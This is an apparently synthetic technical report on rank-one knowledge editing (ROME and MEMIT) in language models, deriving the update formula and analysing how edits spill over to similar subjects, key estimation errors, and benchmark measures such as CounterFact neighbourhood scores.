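# Keys, Values and Spillover to Similar Subjects in Rank-One Knowledge Editing

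## How ROME and MEMIT edit a fact, and how spillover is measured

Knowledge editing changes one fact that a trained language model reproduces, by altering only a small part of the model's weights. It is useful because models contain outdated and false information, and retraining a large one is expensive. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) are two widely used editing methods. Researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion published both in 2022.

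A successful edit can also change a model's answers about subjects that nobody edited. This unwanted change is called spillover, or "bleedover" in some papers. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model may also become more likely to answer "Rome" when asked where the Louvre is. The mechanics of the edit suggest where to look for the cause.

### The MLP layer as a memory

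A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the model GPT-2 XL. Each layer adds two things to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network, works on each token's vector by itself. In outline, for a token with vector x, the MLP computes

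k = σ(W_in γ(x)), then m = Wk

where γ is a normalization, σ a nonlinear function, and m the vector that the MLP adds. ROME and MEMIT leave W_in alone and change only W, the output matrix.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which introduced ROME, treats W as a linear associative memory, an idea that Kohonen and Anderson each put forward in 1972. Any matrix can serve as an approximate lookup table. The input vectors, called keys, are the columns of K, and the outputs wanted for them, called values, are the columns of V. W is chosen to minimize the squared error between WK and V. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention. On this reading, the key that forms at the end of "Eiffel Tower" identifies the tower, and the value that W returns carries what the model has memorized about it, including that it is in Paris.

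The entries of such a table are not independent. Because W is linear, if the keys for the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are similar, a change to W that alters the output for one will generally alter the output for the other. The table is also only a model of what W does. The derivation of ROME assumes that training brought W to the solution of that least-squares problem, although W was not trained by solving it.

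### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. The second adds noise to the subject's tokens, which usually makes the model lose the right answer. The third keeps the noise but restores one internal state to its value from the normal run, to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL got right, noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring a single state in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered as much as 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring MLP outputs at that token, ten layers at a time, recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

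"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to choose layer 18 for edits to GPT-2 XL. It then tested ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalization peaked at layer 18. Some individual facts are exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token in the trace was "Mitsubishi", but ROME is designed to take its key from the end of the name.

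How much weight to give the trace is debatable. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as the default for GPT-J, based on averaged traces, but its subtitle refers to "surprising differences" between such localization and editing. In practice, the layer has become a default setting. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of edits to moral judgements, uses the default layer from the editing library EasyEdit and skips the tracing.

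With the layer fixed, ROME computes the key vector, k*. It runs the model on short texts that start with random prefixes and end in "Eiffel Tower", and records the input to W at the last token of each. It then averages these inputs, because the preceding words affect them.

The next step is to find the value vector, v*. Substituting v* for W's output at that token makes the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Rome". Gradient descent finds v* while the model's weights stay fixed, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a".

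The last step changes W so that it returns v* when it receives k*. ROME chooses the matrix that does this with the smallest total squared error on the old key–value pairs. A closed-form formula gives the solution, which adds a rank-one matrix to W. The old keys are unknown, so the formula instead uses a covariance matrix C, computed from 100,000 keys that the model produces on Wikipedia text. The whole edit takes about two seconds on one GPU.

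That last step enforces the new fact exactly but protects the old ones only in aggregate. The aggregate covers every kind of token in Wikipedia, not just names of subjects, and the method gives no special protection to facts about the Louvre.

The edit also changes the text the model generates for other prompts about the subject. In Meng and colleagues' example, the edited model generates "the symbol of Rome" when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, and it places the tower across from St. Peter's Basilica.

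Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues introduced MEMIT in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022). It computes keys and target vectors for thousands of facts and spreads the required change over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. MEMIT replaces ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares compromise between new and old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies this change as the main difference between the two objectives.

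### CounterFact and the neighbourhood score

Papers on knowledge editing often use three measures. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used in the edit. Generalization is whether it still does so when that prompt is reworded. Specificity, which some papers call locality, is how well the edit preserves answers that it should not affect. In the MEMIT paper's example, an edit makes Michael Jordan a baseball player. If the edit is specific, the model still gives basketball as the sport of Kobe Bryant and Magic Johnson.

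Edits are usually tested on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts that Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. Each record has one edit, two paraphrases of its prompt and up to ten neighbourhood prompts. To find neighbours, Meng and colleagues queried WikiData for other subjects that have the same relation to the same *original* answer. For the Eiffel Tower, located in Paris, the query might return the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. They chose such subjects over random ones because they expected them to lie close to the edited subject in the model's internal space, and so to be more vulnerable to a linear edit.

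"Similar" subjects here are those that share an answer, though they can otherwise be quite different. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and its neighbours include a bank, a television channel, the Turkish Red Crescent and a football club, all with headquarters in Ankara. The neighbour's correct answer is also the one the edit displaces, so if an edit makes "Paris" less likely as well as "Rome" more likely, both changes hurt the neighbour's result. The Eiffel Tower's neighbours do not include landmarks in Berlin or London, so the test does not measure spillover to them.

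The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the newly written one, however small the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that for "The Louvre is located in" the model gives Paris 40% and Rome 1% before the edit, and Paris 21% and Rome 20% after it. The prompt still counts as a success, although the gap has fallen from 39 points to 1. A companion measure, the neighbourhood magnitude, averages the difference between the two probabilities, so it would reflect that fall.

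The first results on this score looked good. In the ROME paper, GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% before editing and 75.4% after a ROME edit, while GPT-J fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact brought GPT-J down to 10.3%. Even before editing, the models preferred the wrong answer on roughly a fifth of the prompts. On zsRE, an older benchmark, GPT-2 XL's score for unrelated facts was 24.2% both before and after ROME edits. Meng and colleagues attributed the lack of change to zsRE's use of an unrelated fact drawn at random.

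The MEMIT paper reports that the neighbourhood score on GPT-J fell from 83.5% to 73.7% after MEMIT made 10,000 edits at once, and to 50.2%, close to chance, after ROME made 10,000 edits in a row. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) later found that the score declines steadily under both methods as single edits accumulate.

### Stricter scores

Exact preservation is an alternative measure. The model generates an answer to the neighbour's prompt before and after the edit, and the edit counts as harmless only if the two answers are identical. This catches an edit that changes the model's location for the Louvre from Paris to Lyon, which the neighbourhood score can miss. However, it also penalises edits that happen to correct the model's existing errors. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer, and an edit that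 changed this answer to "physicist" would count as harmful.

Preservation isn't always stricter than the neighbourhood score, though. If "Rome" overtakes "Paris" while some third word stays on top, the neighbourhood score drops but the generated answer is unchanged. An unedited model scores 100% on preservation by definition but far lower on the neighbourhood score, so figures from the two measures aren't directly comparable. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, report 95.6% "locality" for a corrected version of ROME on ordinary CounterFact edits to GPT-J. That is well above the unedited GPT-J's neighbourhood score, so it presumably measures some form of agreement with the original model and isn't evidence that the correction removed spillover.

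Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, proposed a score that uses the whole distribution over next tokens. Their motivating example is an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome and also makes the model more likely to produce "Vatican", a change that a comparison of "Paris" with "Rome" cannot register. Their neighbourhood KL divergence is

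NKL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / P′(w) )

where P is the unedited model's distribution after a neighbourhood prompt, P′ the edited model's, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Zero means that nothing changed. Any shift counts, including one too small to alter an answer.

How much ROME and MEMIT appear to differ can depend on the score used. On the ordinary CounterFact prompts with GPT-2 XL, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues measured neighbourhood scores of 0.76 for ROME and 0.77 for MEMIT, against 0.78 for the unedited model. These scores are nearly the same, but the KL divergence was about five times higher for ROME (1.5 × 10⁻⁶) than for MEMIT (2.9 × 10⁻⁷).

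Only the ratio is safe to use here, because the printed values look too small to be the sum in the formula. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ on GPT-J could shift the average gap between two next-token probabilities by at most about 0.003, yet the same paper reports that ROME shifts that gap by about 0.02. Perhaps the code averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, which would leave ratios within one model unchanged.

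### Three different failures

Papers use "specificity failure" for at least three very different things. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, measured all three on GPT-J with single edits, using 1,683 facts from CounterFact and a related dataset. Their running example is an edit that changes the Eiffel Tower's location to New York. Each figure below is the percentage of prompts on which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the one introduced by the edit.

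| What goes wrong | Example prompt | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The answer about another subject changes | The Louvre Museum is located in | 82.4 | 79.5 | 82.5 |
| Another relation of the edited subject changes | The color of Eiffel Tower is | 79.7 | 11.9 | 17.4 |
| An answer changes because the prompt mentions the edited subject | Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in | 62.0 | 30.4 | 30.6 |

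After an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in New York, a model may answer "New York" even when asked for the tower's colour. This serious failure occurs because the new value overrides everything else about the tower, not because the model confuses two subjects. The prompt contains "Eiffel Tower", so the key at that token is close to k*, and W returns roughly the value set by the edit.

Edits also spill over when a prompt mentions the edited subject in passing. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues test this with the CounterFact+ benchmark, which puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". ROME's neighbourhood score on GPT-J falls from 0.79 on CounterFact to 0.33 on CounterFact+. The added statement accounts for some of this drop, since the unedited model's score also falls, from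 0.83 to 0.63. But the gap between the unedited and edited models grows from 0.04 to 0.30.

Wang and colleagues attribute both of these failures largely to attention heads that attend heavily to the edited subject's token and carry its new content into the answer. Copying the unedited model's attention weights into ten consecutive middle-to-upper layers of the edited model made the true answer more probable in both tests.

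This report is about spillover to similar subjects, the first row of the table. For a single edit, it is the smallest of the three kinds of spillover by this score, with three points for ROME and no visible effect for MEMIT. It is also the only kind where the prompt never mentions the edited subject. "The Louvre Museum is located in" doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so the edit can only affect the model's computation through the keys of other words, especially the Louvre's.

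## How the update divides into a trigger and a written change

ROME's formula determines how much of an edit each key in a neighbour's prompt receives.

### Deriving the update

With the old keys in K and their values in V, ROME minimizes ‖ŴK − V‖² over new matrices Ŵ that satisfy Ŵk* = v*. The usual way to minimize something under an equality constraint is to add a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ as long as the output. Setting the derivative with respect to Ŵ to zero gives

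ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Meng and colleagues assume that the original W already minimizes the error when there is no constraint, which means that WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. Subtracting this from the equation above removes V, so the edit never needs the old values. Writing C for KKᵀ leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λk*ᵀC⁻¹

The constraint then fixes Λ. Since Ŵk* must equal v*, Λ times the number k*ᵀC⁻¹k* must equal v* − Wk*. That difference, between the output the edit requires for k* and the output W already gives, is the written change, d. The finished formula is

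Ŵ = W + d · (k*ᵀC⁻¹) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Here d is a column and the fraction is a row, so their product is a rank-one matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this property to identify the edited layer. The row acts as a trigger by turning any incoming key into a single number, which scales d.

Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the update, because the constant cancels in the fraction. C can therefore be either a sum or an average over the sampled keys.

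The formula does not require the doubtful assumption that W is already a least-squares solution. We can derive it by minimizing the change to W's present outputs, ‖(Ŵ − W)K‖², under the same constraint. Differentiating then gives (Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ directly, and the rest follows as before. So ROME installs the new value with the smallest total squared change in outputs over the sampled keys, whether or not W works well as a lookup table.

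### What another subject receives

Now multiply the edited matrix by some other key k, such as the one for the Louvre:

Ŵk = Wk + p·d, where p = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

After the edit, the output for the Louvre is its old output, Wk, plus a fraction p of d, the change written for the Eiffel Tower, where p is the overlap coefficient. A single edit adds the same vector d to the output for every other key, scaled by that key's own p. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) derives this for a long series of edits as a sum, which has a single term when there is only one edit.

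For ROME this is exact, because the edit alters one matrix and nothing before it in the network, so the Louvre's key at that layer is the same before and after. The equation also applies at every token of the prompt. "Located" and "in" have their own keys, each with its own p, and the later layers process all of these additions together. Hu and colleagues compute p only at the last token of the subject, the token of most interest, which doesn't quite capture the whole change that a neighbourhood prompt receives.

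The other key receives all of d when p = 1 and none of it when p = 0. A negative p subtracts some of d. p can also exceed 1, because it grows in proportion to the length of k.

Hu and colleagues interpret p geometrically. They whiten the keys, multiplying each by C^(−1/2) so that no direction dominates the collection. The value of p is the dot product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened k*. So p = 0 means that the whitened keys are perpendicular, even if the original keys are not.

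The division by the length of k* makes p asymmetric. In GPT-2 Large, Hu and colleagues' figures imply that an edit to Mac OS X 10.1 would pass 0.87 of its written change to Windows 8.1, while an edit to Windows 8.1 would pass only 0.71 back. The angle is the same both ways, about 38 degrees, but the whitened Windows key is about 11% longer. (Those figures come from the model's first layer, which is not where ROME normally edits.)

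If p were zero between every pair of subjects, editing one would never disturb another at that token. This is impossible in a model like GPT-2 XL, because its keys have 6,400 components. At most 6,400 keys can therefore be mutually perpendicular, and CounterFact alone has 20,391 subjects. Hu and colleagues describe the result as superposition, in which the network fits in more items than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little. How much they overlap for similar subjects has to be measured.

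### A worked example in two dimensions

This example uses invented numbers and keys with two components to show how the pieces interact. Let C = diag(4, 1), meaning that ordinary keys have an average squared size of 4 in the first component and 1 in the second. Let the Eiffel Tower's key be k* = (2, 1). Then k*ᵀC⁻¹ = (0.5, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 2. Let the Louvre's key be (2, 0) and the Champs-Élysées's key be (0, 1).

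| Neighbour | Key | p with C | p with C replaced by the identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Louvre | (2, 0) | 1/2 = 0.5 | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Champs-Élysées | (0, 1) | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.2 |

The Louvre's key matches the tower's in the component where most keys are large. This is a toy version of a shared component, the part of a key that is similar across many subjects and so doesn't identify any of them. Reweighting by C⁻¹ gives this component less weight, and the Louvre's overlap with the tower falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The Champs-Élysées matches the tower in the component that is usually small, so reweighting raises its overlap from 0.2 to 0.5, which shows that C doesn't reduce spillover to every neighbour.

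If ordinary keys have the second moments in C, using C gives the lowest average p² over them of any trigger that still gives k* the full d. That average is 0.5, compared with 0.68 using the identity.

Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* for using the identity matrix instead of C. They mainly address reworded prompts about a subject after an editor has changed several facts about it at once. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, keys for the same fact in differently worded prompts had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. With C in the formula, these small differences still shifted the edited layer's output by about 26.1 on average, more than the roughly 23.3 it could shift without losing the new answer. With the identity, the shift was about 17.4.

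The toy example reproduces this when rewording the prompt changes the rarer component. If the tower's key becomes (2, 0.6), p is 0.8 with C and 0.92 with the identity. If rewording instead changes the common component, giving the key (1.6, 1), the order reverses, and p is 0.9 with C and 0.84 with the identity. This happens because C⁻¹ amplifies differences in some directions and damps them in others.

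Liu and colleagues also consider C unnecessary for protecting other subjects, because the keys of distinct subjects were already nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.04 in their example. That may be fair for arbitrary pairs, but it is weak reassurance about similar subjects, whose keys may overlap much more. Removing C does harm in the toy Louvre example. *SUIT* (2025) keeps the general approach but limits the key to features specific to the entity and the written change to directions that strongly affect the answer's score.

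The Louvre answer changes if the edit gives "Rome" a higher logit than "Paris". Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and a difference of 3 between two words makes one about 20 times as likely as the other. Suppose that the full d raises "Rome" relative to "Paris" by 10 logits, and that "Paris" leads by 3 on the Louvre prompt before the edit, a lead called the prompt's margin. With p = 0.5, the prompt receives 5 logits, so "Rome" ends up ahead by 2 and the answer changes. If d were half as large, the prompt would receive only 2.5 logits, and "Paris" would stay ahead by 0.5.

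If g stands for the logit effect of the full written change and m for the margin, the neighbour flips when

p · g > m

This assumes that a fraction p of d produces a fraction p of d's full effect, which is a large assumption about how everything above the edited layer responds.

### How much overlap an edit can tolerate

A smaller d can also make the edit fail. Suppose that "Paris" led by 4 logits for the Eiffel Tower. Halving d lowers g to 5, so "Rome" leads by only 1 logit on the prompt used in the edit. A reworded prompt with p = 0.8 raises "Rome" by only 4 logits, which ties it with "Paris".

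Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, turn this tension into a set of bounds. Let a be the old answer's lead before the edit and b the lead wanted for the new answer afterwards. In terms of p and g, an edit has to satisfy

- g > a + b on the prompt used for the edit
- p · g > a + b for every rephrasing of the subject
- p · g < m for every other subject, with that subject's own p and m

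With a = 4 and b = 1, g must be above 5 for the edited prompt and below 6 for the Louvre. But for a rephrasing with p = 0.8, g must be above 6.25, so no size of d satisfies all the conditions. The only solutions are to accept a smaller lead or to increase the rephrasing's overlap relative to the Louvre's. Yan and colleagues do the second by training an adapter that changes the keys.

Their lemmas give g a concrete form. In Lemma 4.4 the written change has to satisfy

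(w_new − w_old)ᵀ W_V d > a + b

where w_new and w_old are the output embeddings of the two answers, the vectors that the model uses to score those words, and W_V is the value matrix of an attention layer that carries d to the end of the prompt. Since a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, d must have a length greater than (a + b) / ‖(w_new − w_old)ᵀW_V‖. That is the minimum for a d pointing in the best possible direction. Any other direction needs a longer vector. For b, Yan and colleagues suggest about 2.3 logits as the equivalent of a 90% probability. With only two candidate words the exact figure is ln 9, or about 2.2, and with more rivals it is higher.

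Lemmas 4.6 and 4.7 apply the same reasoning to rephrasings and to other subjects, and Lemma 4.8 converts the results into a minimum overlap for rephrasings and a maximum for everything else. Only the minimum is a necessary condition for a successful edit, although Yan and colleagues present both as necessary. Within their model, a rephrasing below the minimum always fails. The maximum assumes the worst case, in which d points in the direction that does the most damage, so a neighbour below it is safe but one above it may also be safe.

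The bounds also use a different scale from p, because they apply to kᵀC⁻¹k* without dividing it by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Yan and colleagues found a score of 3,898.8 between Michael Jordan and a piece of text ending in "Kobe", and they treat scores above 2,500 as extremely high. Unlike p, this score changes with the scale of C, and converting it to a fraction of the written change requires Michael Jordan's score with himself. The lemmas for rephrasings and other subjects also use v* where the exact formula has d. That probably matters less, because in their ROME edits to LLaMA-2 7B the new values were much longer than the old ones, so v* and d can't be very different.

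The larger simplification is the route from the edited layer to the answer, which the lemmas assume consists only of one attention layer with fixed attention weights. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the route as the most direct one. But ROME edits the 18th of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, and the 30 layers that follow contain MLPs, which are nonlinear, and normalization steps, which rescale each vector according to its size. So half of d need not have half the effect. Experiments by Wang and colleagues also indicate that edits change the attention weights for prompts that mention the edited subject. And because other routes can carry the new answer, a real edit might succeed with a d shorter than Lemma 4.4's minimum.

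This weakens the numerical bounds more than the argument behind them. As long as a larger share of d pushes the answer further towards "Rome", each neighbour still has some threshold, but it isn't m/g and has to be found by running the model.

### Why the blame doesn't split into percentages

In the example, the Louvre's answer flipped with p = 0.5, g = 10 and m = 3. Halving either p or d would have prevented this. If each factor gets credit for the failures that reducing it prevents, both get 100%. The 5 logits can't be divided between the factors either, because setting either one to zero removes all 5. A statement such as "60% of spillover comes from the key" has a definite meaning only for a specified change, such as a better estimate of k* or a d shortened by a third. An experiment can then measure how many failures that change prevents. ROME suits such experiments because it first finds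 the value by optimization and then inserts it with a closed formula. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) gives this clean separation as one reason for reporting its main results on ROME.

Comparing neighbours of the same edit can mislead, because they all face the same d. Which ones fail depends on their overlaps, their margins and how the later layers process d in each prompt. The neighbours in a CounterFact record also share the correct answer and the newly written one, so g would be the same for all of them too in the simplified model of Yan and colleagues. If the neighbours with the highest p turned out to be the ones that fail, that would show that the trigger determines where the damage falls, but not that d is harmless, since d is constant within an edit and so can't correlate with anything there. A d twice as long might have flipped twice as many neighbours and left the correlation unchanged.

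Differences between edits are harder to interpret, since both factors vary. An edit that spills onto all of its neighbours may have an unusually long d or an unusually short key. If k* in the example were (1, 0.5), half its former length in the same direction, the Louvre's overlap would double from 0.5 to 1. The factors are also not independent, because d = v* − Wk* contains the key. And facts that the model holds firmly have a larger a, so they need a larger push.

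The same difficulty appears when two edits interact. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, measure how far two weight changes point in the same direction, using the sum of the products of their matching entries. For edits A and B this is exactly

(d_Aᵀ d_B) × (u_Aᵀ u_B)

where u_A and u_B are the triggers. Chen and colleagues conclude that an editor need only make the written changes overlap less, and they add a penalty that sets most components of each d close to zero. The equation supports that, but it would equally support making the triggers perpendicular and leaving d alone. It also says little about an unedited neighbour of a single edit. The Louvre has no written change of its own for d to be perpendicular to, and it receives p·d regardless. Interactions of this kind matter more when an editor writes many facts and their effects add up.

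### A wrong key and a similar key

A high p can have two causes. One is key estimation error, where the k* used in the edit differs from the keys that the subject produces in real prompts. The other is key overlap, where the two subjects have similar keys even when those keys are measured perfectly.

Suppose the Eiffel Tower's key in real prompts is (2, 1), as before, but the editor estimates it as (2, 0.6), losing some of the component that distinguishes the tower from the Louvre. The Louvre's p rises from 0.5 to 1/1.36, or about 0.74. Of that, 0.5 comes from key overlap and would remain with a perfect estimate, while the other 0.24 comes from the error. This split by subtraction works here, unlike for the product of p and d, because the correct key provides a natural reference point. The tower now receives about 1.18 times d, more than the edit intended. The p for the Champs-Élysées falls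 from 0.5 to 0.44, so a bad estimate can also reduce spillover to a neighbour.

The two causes need different remedies. Better estimation would recover the 0.24, but the Louvre would still receive half of the written change d, enough to flip its answer in the example. Reducing the change the Louvre receives requires different keys, a different weighting from C, or a smaller d. Correcting k* also changes d slightly, unless the experimenter holds d fixed, because ROME finds v* by substituting it directly for the layer's output, without using k*, and then subtracts Wk* to get d.

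## How the key is estimated and where the estimate goes wrong

The update formula takes one key vector for each subject, but a subject such as the Eiffel Tower has a slightly different key in every document that mentions it. The editor therefore has to pick one vector, k*, to stand for all of them.

### Averaging over prefixes

ROME's estimate is the average of the keys that a subject s produces after N random prefixes x₁, …, x_N:

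k* = (1/N) Σ k(xᵢ + s)

ROME varies only the text before the subject because a token's vector in a GPT-style model can't depend on later tokens. The key at "Tower" is the same in "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by". The key therefore carries no information about the prompt's relation unless the relation comes before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is".

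Since the overlap coefficient p is proportional to the incoming key, and the sampled keys average to k*, the subject's own p averages exactly 1 over the sampled prefixes. Its value varies from prefix to prefix, perhaps 0.8 for one and 1.2 for another. Sampling more prefixes moves k* closer to the centre of the subject's keys, but it doesn't reduce the distance between that centre and the key in any particular prompt. It also doesn't help when real prompts differ systematically from the sampled ones. The worst known case is a prompt with nothing before the subject.

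### Two different keys in one formula

ROME's derivation requires the same k* everywhere in the formula. The published code didn't follow this. In the denominator, it combined the averaged key with an unprefixed key, k_u, taken from the subject with no text in front of it. Yang and colleagues found the fault, as did Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, working independently. With the mixed denominator, the fraction of the written change d that a key k receives is

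k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k_u

If k_u is close to k*, this barely differs from p. If k_u is almost perpendicular to k* after whitening, the denominator is close to zero and the fraction becomes enormous for nearly every key. A slightly negative denominator would also reverse the fraction's sign. The exception is k_u itself, which receives exactly d because its numerator equals the denominator, so the edit looks normal at that token however large the update is.

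Yang and colleagues compared 1,000 random edits from CounterFact with others from the same dataset that were known to make a model collapse. The table gives the average size of the two parts of the update and the highest perplexity that any single edit produced. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Before editing, perplexity was 68.77 for GPT-2 XL, 49.04 for GPT-J and 33.18 for Llama-2 7B.

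| Model | Edits | Numerator | Denominator | Highest perplexity, original code | Highest perplexity, averaged key throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | collapsing | 168.55 | 0.04 | 26,084.66 | 70.71 |
| GPT-2 XL | other | 79.91 | 9.60 | 74.32 | 70.28 |
| GPT-J | collapsing | 140.27 | 0.04 | 25,909.24 | 51.77 |
| GPT-J | other | 88.69 | 12.78 | 50.77 | 50.57 |
| Llama-2 7B | collapsing | 4.57 | 0.01 | 10,574.76 | 33.20 |
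| Llama-2 7B | other | 16.52 | 2.63 | 36.68 | 33.55 |

The numerators of the collapsing edits are at most about twice as large as those of other edits, and in Llama-2 they are smaller. The denominators are smaller by a factor of roughly 240 to 320. Suppose one of these subjects would have a denominator of 10 with consistent keys but has 0.04 instead. Each word then receives 250 times the change it should, so a word whose p should be 0.01 receives 2.5 times the full written change.

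In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost all of the edits that cause collapse have a subject that is a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its keys are very unlike those of later tokens. Yang and colleagues saw the same separation for the first tokens of ordinary prompts, and it disappeared when they put random text in front of the problem subjects. Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 normally avoid the problem because their tokenizers insert a special marker at the start of the input, so the subject never comes first. These models also collapse when the marker is removed. The encoder of T5, in which tokens can attend to both earlier and later tokens, shows no difference between first tokens and the rest.

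Position embeddings, the vectors that encode where a token stands in the text, account for only part of this. Giving the first token the second token's position embedding didn't fully prevent collapse. The Llama-2 collapses in the table are a separate case. They come from 21 of CounterFact's 21,919 records, all with subjects that end in a full stop, and Yang and colleagues don't explain them.

Using the averaged key throughout prevents the collapse, as the last column shows, but the edit then mostly fails on these subjects. Efficacy, which normally exceeds 90%, was 5.19% on GPT-2 XL and 30.59% on GPT-J. The edit fails because the tiny number k*ᵀC⁻¹k_u is the numerator of the unprefixed key's own p in the corrected formula, so a prompt that starts with the subject receives almost none of d. The original code had compensated for the mismatch at that one token by inflating the update everywhere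 else. When Yang and colleagues put one of the sampled prefixes before the test prompts, efficacy rose to 100% on both models, but generalization rose only from 14.29% to 16.88% on GPT-2 XL.

*Rebuilding ROME* tested a corrected version, r-ROME, on long series of edits. A single bad edit with the original code could produce a huge update to GPT-J and immediately degrade its performance on other tasks. Updates with r-ROME were orders of magnitude smaller and grew smoothly, and GPT-J did not collapse over 5,000 consecutive edits.

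The mixed-key fault causes general damage, not spillover to similar subjects. Both versions of the code use the same trigger direction, k*ᵀC⁻¹, and differ mainly in its scale. The Louvre's share of the edit grows by the same factor as that of "and" or "because", so the model can no longer predict ordinary text. A few such edits in a test set would still lower the neighbourhood score, even though similarity isn't the cause.

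A milder form of the fault could still matter for ordinary edits. If the mixed denominator is 20% too small, every neighbour receives 25% more than it should. The available comparison suggests this has little practical effect. Yan and colleagues made single edits with both ROME and r-ROME and counted how many related facts survived.

| Model | ROME | r-ROME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 96.1% | 95.8% |
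| Mistral 7B | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.6% | 96.2% |

The differences are under a point and are not all in the same direction. So the best-known error in ROME's keys explains some severe failures but, on this evidence, almost none of the ordinary spillover to similar subjects.

### When the wording changes

Even a consistent k* has to match the keys that arise in other prompts. Yan and colleagues measured this match for 100 CounterFact subjects in layer 5 of LLaMA-2. They compared each subject's original key with its keys under three changes, using the whitened dot product of the two keys divided by that of the original key with itself. An unchanged key scores 1, and the measure is close to p.

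They first changed the subject's name, using ten alternatives from GPT-4o mini for each subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". The score generally fell below 0.4, in some cases to the level of randomly chosen keys. Shuffling the tokens of the name had a similar effect. Adding 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text lowered the scores less but still spread them between about 0.2 and 0.9.

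In a separate test on 400 facts, ROME edits succeeded on 100% of the original prompts, 61.0% of prompts with another name for the subject, 89.8% of prompts with the long context and 13.0% of prompts with a shuffled name. The shuffled result shouldn't count for much as a failure, because a string such as "ia Sloven" isn't a name for anything, and it's not obvious that an edit about Slovenia should apply to it.

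The 61.0% is higher than the low similarity scores might suggest. If the two samples are comparable, many of those prompts gave the new answer while receiving less than half of d. An edit that works with so little of d also risks changing answers about similar subjects, because a different subject with a p of 0.4 would receive as much of d as a prompt about the edited subject with the same p.

Changing the rest of the sentence also changes the subject's key, and more so in later layers. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, used GPT-J and the first 500 records of MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that chain two facts together. They extracted the subject's key from the original editing prompt and from a rephrased one. The average cosine similarity between the two keys fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about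 0.50 at layer 25.

These cosines aren't comparable to Yan and colleagues' scores, though they look much better. MQuAKE's rephrasings change the question around the subject but keep the subject's name. Cosine similarity also leaves out the reweighting by C⁻¹.

He and colleagues then edited different layers and tested the results. The MQuAKE columns in the table show how often the model gave the edited answer to a rephrased question, with edits to the first fact in a chain listed before edits to the second. The CounterFact columns are based on 100 edits.

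| Edited layer | MQuAKE, first fact | MQuAKE, second fact | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact neighbourhood score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 72.1 | 98.5 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 92.5 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 73.0 | 65.6 |

Success on rephrased questions falls as the keys become less similar, and He and colleagues conclude that the drift is partly responsible. It seems to be only part of the cause, because other things also change with depth, including how many layers remain to carry the new answer from the subject to the end of the prompt.

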